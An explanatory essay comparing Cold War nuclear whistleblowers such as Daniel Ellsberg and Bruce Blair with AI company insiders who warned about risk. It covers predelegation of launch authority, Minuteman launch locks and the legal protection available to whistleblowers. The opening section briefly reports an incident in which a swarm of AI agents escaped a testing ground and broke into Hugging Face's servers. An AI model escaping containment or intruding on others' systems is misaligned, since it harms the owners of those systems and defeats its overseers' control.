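# Nuclear insiders who leaked and AI company employees who warned

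## Who are the two groups of insiders, and what separates a leak from a warning?

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone, inside or outside the organisation, who may be able to act on it. Two groups of insiders have blown the whistle on technologies that might kill very large numbers of people. The older group worked on US nuclear weapons during the Cold War, as analysts, planners and missile officers. The younger group works or used to work at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its members began to speak out together in 2024.

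Insiders matter in both nuclear weapons and AI because secrecy hides the danger from everyone else. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded mainly by the Air Force, briefed the new Kennedy administration on nuclear policy. He had just finished a study of nuclear command and, according to a University of Massachusetts profile, had found that President Eisenhower gave military commanders authority to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington or if the president was incapacitated. Like most Americans, Ellsberg had believed that only the president could order a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified papers, released the first documentary evidence of such orders in March 1998, 37 years after Ellsberg's briefing.

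In the AI example, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a detailed report followed in late August from METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report weakens this conclusion slightly, though METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation.

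### Leaks, warnings and protected disclosures

A leak discloses secret or confidential material to outsiders without permission, while a warning is an insider's public statement of danger that reveals little or no such material. Ellsberg leaked when he gave *The New York Times* the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, and readers could judge the government by its own documents. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter by Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), is a warning. Its thirteen signers, six of them anonymous, were all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI might cause harms up to human extinction and that the companies knew more about the risks than they shared. They attached no test results or internal papers, so a sceptical reader had little besides the signers' identities by which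 to judge their claims.

It can be hard to say whether an insider had permission. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a study of how the US government treats leaks to the press, finds that much of what people call leaking is neither fully authorised nor fully unauthorised. Pozen calls these cases "pleaks", a cross between a leak and a deliberate plant.

Whistleblowing is the wider term, and scholars define it differently. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, describes an analysis by Peter Jubb in which the recipient must be outside the organisation and the information must become public. That would exclude much of what insiders do, since many of them go to their own managers first. A definition that also counts reports made inside the organisation suits these cases better.

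One person can do several of these things, as Bruce Blair, a former Air Force missile officer, did. According to a passage from *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), which a reader quoted on the German site Telepolis, Blair wrote letters to the Air Force after leaving the service in 1974, about the risk that terrorists might seize control of missiles. He then went through intermediaries in Congress, and in 1977 he published an article with a co-author. Ellsberg leaked first and later warned, giving hundreds of speeches on nuclear danger in the decades after the Pentagon Papers.

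A protected disclosure is a report whose content, recipient and basis in reasonable belief all meet the law's conditions for shielding the reporter from punishment. An employee may be right about a danger and still have no protection, because the danger breaks no law or because the employee told a journalist instead of an official. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose own tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are weak, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the tests. Bullock and Arnold doubted that, under the law in mid-2025, an employee fired for reporting this to the government would have any legal remedy. California has since passed SB-53, a law that covers some reports of this kind.

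Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other punishment for having reported a concern. Employers rarely agree that the report was the reason for the punishment. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, it said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said that they had put safety ahead of the company's interests. Using official channels does not always protect people. Delmas describes four employees of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, who raised concerns only through lawful internal routes. The FBI harassed all four, and the Department of Justice prosecuted one of them, Thomas Drake. By contrast, Peter Buxtun, a US Public Health Service employee, filed two internal protests about the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and then leaked the story to a newspaper, and he was not sued for it.

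### How a nuclear order is meant to travel

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress, advisers may object, but neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule the order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how a launch order is given and carried out. If satellites detect missiles heading for the United States, command centres assess the warning and call the president into an emergency conference. The president may then have less than ten minutes to decide. A military aide always stays nearby with a briefcase, the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike plans. To give an order, the president chooses a plan and proves their identity with a code on a card, the "biscuit". This code cannot launch missiles by itself. The Pentagon's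 command centre turns the choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles. Launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. On land, five crews of two officers share control of fifty missiles. Each crew unlocks the missiles and turns its keys at the set time. Two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would still fly if the other six officers refused, and nobody could call them back.

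The president can also start this process without an incoming attack, and much of the system is designed for speed. Under predelegation, a president authorizes military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies without a further order. Eisenhower approved such instructions between 1956 and 1960. Burr (2025), a historian of nuclear policy at the National Security Archive, says they applied if a nuclear attack killed both the president and the vice president. Knight-Boyle describes broader conditions, in which the 1959 instructions let certain commanders act against a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to. That version leaves a lot to the commander's judgment of how much time there is. Later presidents cut back these powers, and the last formal predelegation appears to have ended in 1992.

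Launch locks, which official texts often call permissive action links, restrain crews at the bottom of the chain of command by stopping a nuclear weapon from being armed or launched without a code. A code controller quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the land-based missiles, compares the system to a single-action pistol: "Enabling the missile is like cocking that gun." The crew still has to launch it. The lock restrains a crew only if the crew does not already have the code. Blair (2015) says crews did have it before 1977, but the Air Force has disputed his account before Congress.

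### What AI company staff can see

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff use models that the public does not yet have, and test what those models can do and how easily users can get past their safeguards. Staff may also learn of security breaches, or of weaknesses that would let a thief copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Outsiders see only the finished product and what the company publishes about it. Outside evaluators, which are independent organisations with access to a company's models, staff or records, can see more, but usually on terms that the company has agreed. Bullock and Arnold add that the people who helped to build a model are often the only ones who know enough to recognise its risks.

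But the two groups know different kinds of things. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, estimated that 600 million people would die if the United States carried out its plan for general nuclear war. They were answering a question that Ellsberg had drafted for President Kennedy. The estimate concerned existing weapons and a plan that the military was ready to execute. Some AI insiders know of comparable facts, such as a failed test or a break-in, but much of what the signers of the 2024 letter feared lay in the future. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, had worked on forecasting at OpenAI and left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it tried to build human-level AI. Even a well-informed forecast is harder for an outsider to check than a document.

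### State secrets and company secrets

Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted. Disclosing it without authority can be a crime, but is not always one. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) points out that no single US statute covers every unauthorised disclosure. Instead, several laws overlap, including the Espionage Act of 1917. Disclosing national defence information can bring up to ten years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Law and Leaks to the Press*, and an agency can discipline its staff for a leak whether or not prosecutors act.

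Prosecutors have seldom used these powers against people who leak to the press. Pozen counted roughly a dozen such cases in the 96 years after the Espionage Act, eight of them under President Obama. He thinks prosecutions are rare because senior officials benefit from leaks and so have little wish to stop them. That may well explain the overall pattern, but an analyst in 1961 could not have known from it whether he would be one of the few prosecuted. Whistleblower laws did not protect him either. According to Delmas, the main federal statute, which dates only from 1989, excludes employees of the intelligence agencies.

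A company cannot classify information, so it protects its secrets mainly through contracts and its power over jobs and money, although stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime. A non-disclosure agreement forbids a person to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when it is based on public facts. These agreements put more pressure on employees when the company can threaten their vested equity, the stake they have already earned. OpenAI did this to departing staff until the practice became public in May 2024. Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* from AIWI, a group that helps AI insiders find legal support. Courts might have declined to enforce such agreements against a genuine whistleblower, but Bullock and Arnold think the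 threat of a lawsuit can still keep people quiet.

A person who breaks a company's secrecy therefore usually risks a career and a lot of money, while a person who breaks the state's may also risk prison. The actual penalties have been more uneven than that. In the table, the year of learning for AI staff is the period when they worked at the company, since most have not tied their concern to a single date.

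| Person | Position | Learned | Disclosed | Route | Personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ellsberg | RAND analyst | 1961 (nuclear plans) | 1971 (Vietnam papers); 2017 (full nuclear account) | Leak to newspapers; book | Prosecution over the Vietnam papers, which a judge dismissed in 1973 |
| Bruce Blair | Air Force missile officer | By 1974 | 1977; in detail 2004 | Letters to the Air Force, Congress, articles | No known penalty |
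| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI governance researcher | About 2022–24 | 2024 | Online posts, open letter | About $1.7–2 million in equity at risk; OpenAI later said it would not cancel it |
| William Saunders | OpenAI research engineer | About 2021–24 | 2024 | Open letter, Senate testimony | No known penalty; later joined Anthropic |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind researcher | By 2024 | 2024 | Open letter | No known penalty; kept his job |
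| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | OpenAI safety researchers | By 2026 | October 2026 | Public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups | Dismissal, before the letter; the reason is in dispute |

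## What did Daniel Ellsberg know about nuclear war plans, and why did he publish so late?

Ellsberg spent the summer of 1958 at RAND and joined its staff in June 1959, after Harvard and three years in the Marine Corps. He was a committed Cold Warrior at the time. People at RAND believed, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and they worked on how to protect enough American weapons from a surprise attack to be able to hit back. In a 2017 interview rebroadcast in Fresh Air's *Remembering Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers* (2023), Ellsberg recalled working about 70 hours a week that first summer and feeling that he and his colleagues were trying to save the world. He was interested in how people decide when their information is poor, and he cared most about the case of a commander who has to choose, on an ambiguous warning, whether to launch nuclear weapons.

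### What he learned in the Pacific

In the autumn of 1959, RAND lent Ellsberg to a Navy research team studying nuclear command for Admiral Harry Felt, the head of US forces in the Pacific. Felt let the team talk to anyone and see anything, and over two years it visited every command post in the region. *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (Ellsberg, 2009) describes a drill on Okinawa. When the klaxon sounded, jeeps rushed pilots to fighter-bombers that had to be ready to leave within ten minutes. Each plane carried a hydrogen bomb with the force of 1.1 million tons of high explosive.

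Ellsberg learned of Eisenhower's predelegation on these trips. He wrote that Felt had passed the same authority down to his own subordinates, again for use if they lost contact with their superiors. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg said that the authority went to the Seventh Fleet and from there to officers further down. The link between Washington and Hawaii failed about once a day, as did the link between Hawaii and the western Pacific. If an officer could not reach headquarters during a crisis, the cause could have been the start of a war or just a radio fault.

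A conversation with the commander at Kunsan, an air base in South Korea, stayed with Ellsberg. The commander said he would send his planes off if he thought they were in danger, and he clearly believed that a base commander had the right to do so. The pilots were supposed to circle at a meeting point and return if they received no further order. Ellsberg asked what they would do if they heard nothing, since silence might also mean that the base had been destroyed. The commander thought most of them would come back, but said that if one went ahead, the rest might as well go too. Ellsberg also found that the military had no message for calling planes back once the crews had received a genuine order to attack.

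### One plan for every war

Ellsberg took these findings to the White House in January 1961. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, arranged for him to brief McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, alone. By that spring Ellsberg was on loan to the office of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, drafting new guidance for the war planners. His draft of 9 May 1961 is on the *Doomsday Machine* pages of his website.

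Ellsberg was trying to replace the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which combined all US nuclear forces in one attack. The Joint Chiefs thought a general war might start in three ways: the United States might escalate a conventional fight, strike first because a Soviet attack seemed imminent, or retaliate after a surprise attack. According to Ellsberg, the target list was the same in all three cases. It included the large cities of the Soviet Union and China, even if China had nothing to do with the war. The military would hold nothing in reserve. Eisenhower had insisted on a single plan largely to save money, because a plan for limited war with the Soviets would have let the Army ask for many more divisions.

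Officers on the Air Force planning staff told Ellsberg that nobody had ever worked out how many people the plan would kill, so he drafted a question about it to trap the Joint Chiefs. They would have to admit they had no estimate or hurriedly make one up, which would probably be absurdly low. Either answer would give McNamara some leverage over them. Ellsberg asked only about the Soviet Union and China so that the planners could not ask for more time to estimate deaths in Albania. Robert Komer, who worked under Bundy, sent the question in Kennedy's name.

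The Joint Chiefs had an answer and did not seem embarrassed by it. They sent a graph showing 275 million deaths in the first hours, rising to 325 million after six months. Ellsberg then drafted a second question about the rest of the world. The reply added roughly 100 million deaths in eastern Europe, perhaps another 100 million in western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million more in mostly neutral countries near the Soviet bloc and China, such as Finland, Austria and India. This brought the total to about 600 million, excluding deaths from Soviet retaliation. Ellsberg later learned that the total also excluded deaths by fire, which the planners thought too hard to predict, and he came to believe that the real toll would have been at least a billion.

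Ellsberg kept working on the plans anyway. In *An Ordinary Insanity* (2026), a short film Judith Ehrlich recorded about a year before his death, he concedes that his improved plan would have been no less destructive if carried out.

### How he copied the papers and lost them

By 1969 Ellsberg had turned against the Vietnam War. He had also met young men who were going to prison rather than be drafted, and he said he would never have thought of risking prison without their example. Mal Warwick on Books quotes a passage in which he dates his copying from the autumn of 1969 to August 1970, when he left RAND. Copiers then took one page at a time, so he spent his nights in a small advertising office owned by a friend of a friend. Police turned up twice because the owner had set off the burglar alarm. On one of those nights they found his 13-year-old son helping with the copying and his 10-year-old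 daughter cutting "top secret" off the pages with scissors.

Ellsberg was copying both the Pentagon Papers, about 7,000 pages long, and a second collection from his nuclear work that was at least as large, according to Norris (2018), in *Daniel Ellsberg's Essential Truths About Our Nuclear Age*. Reviewers have tended to describe the second collection as official papers, and Graff (2018), in *Daniel Ellsberg's Doomsday Machine*, writes of thousands of documents on war plans. But Ellsberg told Democracy Now! that he had copied essentially his notes, some with word-for-word excerpts, and not the plans themselves. A summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2018) likewise mentions his notes and some related government documents. Readers would have had to take an analyst's notes partly on trust, whereas they could judge the Pentagon Papers as the government's own history.

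Ellsberg thought the nuclear papers were more important than the Vietnam papers, but bombs were falling on Vietnam and he wanted to shorten the war. He decided to release the Vietnam papers first and the nuclear papers after the trial he expected. He called this a "tactical judgment", as quoted in a review in Undark.

*The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers in June 1971. Ellsberg went into hiding and gave the nuclear papers to his brother Harry, who buried them in his compost heap. When FBI agents started poking at the heap, Harry moved the papers to the local dump. He put them in a box and a green rubbish bag, buried them in a bluff and marked the spot with an old iron stove. That summer Tropical Storm Doria hit the dump, scattered the rubbish down the hill and moved the stove about 100 yards. Harry and a few helpers searched for a year or two, once with a mechanical digger,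 and found many green bags but not the papers.

Ellsberg had meanwhile surrendered in Boston on 28 June 1971. He faced charges under the Espionage Act, among others, and a possible 115 years in prison. In 1973 the judge dismissed the case after it emerged that Nixon administration officials had directed secret operations to discredit or silence him, including a tap on his phone and a break-in at his psychiatrist's office. The dismissal was a response to this misconduct and did not establish that Ellsberg had a right to release secrets, so it would not protect him if he released nuclear ones.

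### Why he waited

Ellsberg published some of what he knew before *The Doomsday Machine* came out in 2017. *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, notes that his 2002 memoir, *Secrets*, already included an estimate of deaths from the 1961 plan. His 2009 essay included the figure of 600 million, the briefing of Bundy, and Felt's delegation. The 2017 book added the full account and the story of the copied and lost papers, which he had kept secret for nearly half a century. But even *Secrets* appeared 41 years after he saw the graph.

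The lost papers were a large part of Ellsberg's explanation, and he called the loss a very great disappointment that lasted 40 years. In 2018, Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, asked him why he had waited so long if this was the message that really mattered, and Ellsberg replied that publishers had not been very interested in books about nuclear weapons. Writing on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog in June 2023, Wellerstein found this unconvincing because publishers had brought out many such books since the 1970s, and during the nuclear fears of the 1980s some would surely have wanted one from the man behind the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg could also have written the book without the lost papers, since he still had extensive notes from the 1970s and an exceptional memory.

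Wellerstein suspects that Ellsberg was protecting himself and his family. Ellsberg believed that releasing nuclear secrets would endanger his freedom far more than releasing the Pentagon Papers had. He had already narrowly escaped life in prison. He told Wellerstein that whistleblowers very often divorce and that he was grateful to still be with his wife. By 2017, many of the people in the book were dead, the events were over 50 years old, and the government was less likely to prosecute a man in his eighties. Donald Trump's presidency had also revived public interest in nuclear war.

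This is informed guesswork, but Ellsberg's own statements support much of it. He said in 2017 that he had been certain the nuclear papers would put him in prison for life. He readily accepted smaller penalties, and by the film's count police arrested him more than 80 times at protests. Asked in *The Man Who Leaked the Pentagon Papers Is Scared* (Kingsbury, 2023) why so few insiders speak up, he answered that people with security clearances spend a lifetime proving they can keep secrets, until being trusted becomes part of who they are. He was talking about others, but he had also told *New York* magazine that keeping secrets had been his career and that he had not lost the aptitude.

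Wellerstein does concede that Ellsberg could not have written the same book much earlier. The book depends on records that came out in later decades, especially those on the Cuban missile crisis, which had looked entirely different to Ellsberg while he was working on it in 1962.

Ellsberg still had another classified study after the storm, which he had taken at the same time as the Pentagon Papers. In the spring of 2021, aged 90, he called Charlie Savage, a reporter at *The New York Times*, and offered it to him. Morton Halperin, a RAND consultant, had finished the study in 1966. It covers the 1958 crisis, when China shelled islands that Taiwan controlled. The government had published a censored version years before. The full text showed how hard senior US generals had pushed for a nuclear first strike on mainland China, although they accepted that the Soviet Union might retaliate and that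 millions would die. One Air Force commander liked the idea of bombing only airfields at first, because it might head off "misguided humanitarians" who wanted to keep the war non-nuclear.

Tension over Taiwan was rising again in 2021, and Ellsberg wanted the public to see how officials had reasoned during an earlier crisis. He also hoped to be prosecuted, so that the Supreme Court might decide whether the government can use the Espionage Act against people who inform the public. The government never charged him. The same uncensored study is on his website among the documents for the 2017 book. He seems to have posted it when the book came out, which would mean he had already leaked it once and hardly anyone had noticed.

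The storm is a good explanation for why Ellsberg released no nuclear papers after his trial in 1973, but it doesn't account well for the decades of delay that followed, when he still had his notes, his memory and at least one top secret study. Fear of a second prosecution probably explains more of that delay.

### What the official record bears out

Ellsberg wrote the book from memory, his notes and declassified records, some of which he had requested himself. Nearly everyone else in the story has died. Wellerstein found that Ellsberg remembered dates and the wording of memos far better than most people do, but warned that a clear memory can still be wrong.

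Declassified documents confirm Eisenhower's predelegation, though not every detail of it. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961, the month of Ellsberg's briefing, that a subordinate commander might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. This fits Ellsberg's recollection that the subject had caught Bundy's attention. Kennedy left the instructions in place. Two years later McNamara worried, much as Ellsberg had, that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in 1964 McNamara recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions.

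But Ellsberg often described the rules too loosely. He said a commander could act if communications with Washington failed, when the instructions also required an attack. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the triggers, which included a submarine firing missiles at the United States and a major assault on large US forces abroad. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president. A September 1964 memo from Bundy to Johnson, which the National Security Archive published later in 1998, sets out further limits. Commanders could act without trying to consult the president only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. If Soviet forces attacked US troops overseas and the president was out of reach, commanders could strike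 those forces, but not the Soviet Union itself unless the United States was also under attack. The commander-in-chief of US forces in Europe could still have used nuclear weapons if a conventional invasion overwhelmed US troops in West Germany.

There is little evidence beyond Ellsberg's word that Felt delegated the authority further. Eisenhower said in June 1958 that giving it to a "local commander" would be "getting pretty far out", although he allowed that the need for speed might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each to certify that he had shown them to nobody. In December he said that commanders should not pass the authority down without specific presidential approval. So if Felt did pass it down, he either had an approval that is still secret or went against the president's wishes. Burr's list of the commanders who held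 the authority does not name the Pacific commander, though the list is explicitly incomplete. The Archive's accounts of the 1998 and 2001 releases contain nothing that confirms Ellsberg's claim, but he may well be right, since he had questioned officers on the spot. His claim is more alarming than predelegation itself because it puts the decision in the hands of people Eisenhower did not choose.

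*Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, a 1975 Congressional Research Service report to a House subcommittee, touched on predelegation but drew only on open sources. The subcommittee held hearings in 1976 under the title *First use of nuclear weapons preserving responsible control*. Predelegation was therefore being discussed publicly a few years after Ellsberg lost his papers, but documentary proof took another two decades to emerge. When officials released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, they withheld parts, apparently because the Defense Department objected that some of the text concerned war plans then in effect.

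The single war plan is documented in outline. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961) is the text of the briefing that Kennedy heard in September 1961, and the political scientist Scott Sagan published it in 1987. Ellsberg said that the plan covered every Soviet town of more than 25,000 people. A June 1961 report by the Joint Chiefs puts the threshold at about 50,000. The lower number appears in an official study from 1958, so he may have confused the two.

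Ellsberg's figure of 600 million deaths is only partly supported, because nobody has found the graph or the table he remembered. In a June 1961 report, the Joint Chiefs estimated that a full attack would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. Burr (2023) compares that total of 212 million with Ellsberg's 600 million, but this overstates the mismatch because the two totals cover different countries. For the Soviet Union and China alone, Ellsberg remembered 325 million deaths within six months. Later deaths might explain part of the gap, but he remembered 275 million in the first hours alone. The figures for Eastern Europe are harder to reconcile. The June report gives about 2.6 million casualties in Poland, while Ellsberg remembered a table showing 100 million dead across the region. Perhaps his table counted fallout that the report left out.

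Official estimates varied widely even within that summer. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) describes another briefing Kennedy heard in July. In that scenario the Soviet Union attacked first, and 143 million people in the Soviet Union and China were dead a month later. Burr does not dismiss Ellsberg's number. He notes that many Pentagon records from the early 1960s are still unprocessed at the National Archives, so the paper may yet turn up.

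### What a release in 1971 could have changed

Some of the lost material was already old by 1971. Military planners had replaced the plan that Ellsberg read in 1961, although the National Security Archive (2007) found that the first revision under McNamara was still massively destructive. But on predelegation, Ellsberg would have been telling Americans about rules that were still in force. On his first day in office in August 1974, President Ford put into effect emergency instructions for using nuclear weapons that went back to Eisenhower, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

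Ellsberg would also have shown that a president had misled the public. During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about predelegation, and Johnson denied that it existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not. The Pentagon Papers caused outrage by exposing the same kind of falsehood about Vietnam. Ellsberg had great faith in timely disclosure. He believed that releasing the papers in his Pentagon safe could have stopped Congress from authorising the Vietnam War in 1964, and one of the two senators who had voted against it told him so.

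Publishing earlier might have had only a limited effect. Nixon already knew how many people the war plan would kill and wanted alternatives to it. His efforts led to a 1974 directive that called for smaller attacks, but planners were still producing options that needed large numbers of weapons into the 1980s. If presidents could not get the plans scaled back, newspaper readers probably could not have done so quickly. Ellsberg's papers were also mostly notes, so officials could have denied their contents, as Johnson had denied Goldwater's claim, although a prosecution would have made that denial hard to keep up.

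Publication might also have done harm, because details of failed radio links and delegated authority would have shown the Soviet Union where American command was weak. Ellsberg thought some delegation was unavoidable, since without it a single bomb on Washington could prevent retaliation. But delegation can deter an attack on the capital only if the other side knows about it, which is a reason not to keep it secret.

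The strongest reaction might have come from western Europe. In 1958 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, warned that the predelegation instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or expel US forces. Those governments might also have learned from Ellsberg's notes that fallout from American bombs could kill 100 million of their own people if the wind blew the wrong way.

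## What did former missile officers reveal about the controls on nuclear launch?

Ellsberg worried about commanders who might start a nuclear war without the president, while Bruce Blair's concern was the crews at the bottom of the chain of command, because he had served on one. He was in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, partly in an underground launch control centre in Montana. He and a crewmate controlled ten Minuteman II missiles and had backup responsibility for 40 more, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Bruce G. Blair, Acclaimed Expert on the Risks of Nuclear War* (2020).

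In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, an order to raise the alert level reached Blair's bunker just before midnight. He recalled that night in an interview for the National Park Service's *Bruce Blair*. He and his crewmate took the launch keys and codes out of the safe and strapped themselves into their chairs in case a nuclear explosion shook the bunker. These preparations saved only a few seconds, since a crew could already fire its missiles within a minute of receiving an order. Each warhead was about 80 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. His 24-hour shifts left him plenty of time to wonder whether a launch order might one day come by mistake.

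### A lock with a known combination

A launch lock is meant to stop other people besides launch crews. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or come under pressure, and America's allies, who were the original worry. Kennedy ordered locks for US weapons in Europe in June 1962, according to *The Nuclear Launch Code* (Commonplace Facts, 2020). Allied soldiers could not get at a missile in Montana, so the lock there had to stop the crew itself or anyone who captured the bunker.

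Blair (2015) used an unclassified technical manual from June 1973 to explain the Minuteman mechanism. A missile did not respond to launch commands until it received an "enable" command from the crew's control panel. That panel took its code from a second panel with eight thumbwheels, small numbered dials. According to the manual, the thumbwheels normally stood at 00000000. To unlock the missiles in wartime, a crew member turned a switch on the second panel 45 degrees to the right. The launch checklist had no step for dialling in a code. The crew only had to make sure that nobody had accidentally moved a wheel off zero.

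Knowing the number was not enough to start a war. HuffPost pointed out that a launch also involved a locked safe, keys that two people had to turn together, and codes to verify the order. But crews used the codes only to check that an order was genuine, and the missiles could be launched without them. Blair and Brewer (1977), in *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs*, worked out that four officers acting together could have fired a squadron's fifty missiles without an order, because two crews were enough to launch them. The lock that the number opened should have prevented this, but all four officers knew the number. A single crew could also try to launch the missiles, but its command would take effect only after a delay of hours, and any other crew could block it in the meantime.

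Blair and Brewer, both at Yale, were even more concerned about outsiders. The Air Force had recently let thousands of visitors a year into working launch centres without security clearance. A visitor gave a name and social security number, usually nobody checked them, and the visitor could bring a group of up to about eight. The instructions for arming and launching the missiles were unclassified, so intruders could have rehearsed them. Blair and Brewer thought a launch crew could no more fight off a takeover than an airline crew could stop a hijacking. They added that the Air Force said it had since corrected any weaknesses but would not tell them how.

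In January 2004 Blair asked Robert McNamara what he had believed about these locks when he was defense secretary. McNamara replied confidently that he had personally made sure the Minuteman force had them. Blair then told him that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, had set them all to zeros. "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," McNamara said. "Who the hell authorized that?" Blair published the exchange that February on the website of the Center for Defense Information, a research organisation he headed. By his account, SAC worried much less about unauthorised launches than about safeguards that might interfere with authorised ones. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar who looked at Blair's evidence, agreed that SAC had generally resisted technical safeguards for this reason.

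McNamara's outrage is good evidence that the civilian leadership did not know, but it doesn't show who made the decision, or when. Blair's accounts also differ. In 1977 he and Brewer wrote that the Minuteman launch centres had no such locks and urged the Air Force to install them. In 2004 he wrote that the locks had been there all along and described the earlier article as a call to activate them. The accounts may differ only in whether they count a lock with a known combination as a lock, because the crew could launch in either case.

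### What the Air Force denied

The 2004 article attracted some notice at first, including a two-line item on Military.com, *Launch Codes for Dummies* (2004). It spread widely only at the end of 2013, when the story had become exaggerated. *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos Was* (2013) overstates the period of the all-zero code by five years, since the missile entered service in 1962 and the lock changed in 1977. Congress asked the Pentagon for an explanation, and in January 2014 the press published the Air Force's reply. The Air Force said that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile, and that the launch centres did not store the codes.

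Blair answered in March 2015 by comparing the 1973 manual with its successor of March 1978. In the later manual, the thumbwheels are normally set to P7P7P7P7P7P7, and a new checklist step has a crew member insert an unlock code. He wrote that no earlier manual in the series mentioned unlock codes. He also quoted SAC's declassified history of 1977, according to which SAC had to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from it. After that, the code would arrive only with a launch order. So the code had been in the bunker until 1977, and the Air Force had described the later procedure to Congress as though it had applied throughout the 1970s.

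The remaining dispute is whether the eight zeros were themselves the code. The manual has the thumbwheels set to zero, and the SAC history confirms that crews could unlock their missiles without a code from outside. Blair said the zeros were the code and that the missiles would not have launched without them. Yet in the 1973 manual, turning the switch makes a "secure code" available to the control panel. Perhaps the equipment held some other code, and the zeros were just the setting at which the panel released it. The Air Force's denial would then be literally true but misleading, because crews would still have had everything they needed to unlock the missiles.

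Blair had other reasons to distrust Air Force assurances. In 1962 the Air Force claimed that Minuteman safety was perfect, but that year's crew manual warned that after one kind of alarm, one more error or fault could start a countdown. Crews could hold off the launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair wrote, SAC could only send a security team to park its truck on the silo lid, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile as the lid slid open. Teams parked trucks on lids several times during the Cold War, when instruments wrongly indicated a launch or for other reasons.

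Blair and Brewer complained in 1977 that officials could discredit an informed outsider by hinting at secret evidence that contradicted him. Blair could rebut the 2014 denial because the manuals were unclassified and the government had released the SAC history. Without these documents, he would have had only his memories as a former lieutenant to offer against the Air Force's account.

### Why the lock changed in 1977

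The Air Force changed the lock mainly to save money. SAC wanted fewer crews, and a programme called Rivet Save cut the number of Minuteman crew members by a third, according to Nuclear Companion. Two crews had taken turns underground on the old 36-hour tours. A former missile officer who writes the blog Rainbow Arc of Fire (2012) recalls that the Air Force then let many officers leave early, and that those who stayed worked 24-hour shifts in the bunker in pairs, with one of the two allowed to sleep.

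That arrangement conflicted with the two-man rule, which required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons or their controls. If one officer was asleep, the other was alone with a panel that could unlock the missiles. SAC therefore took the code out of the bunker. Blair wrote that crews had been sleeping on duty all along and that the Air Force had ignored it, so the danger that SAC fixed in 1977 existed before the new rota.

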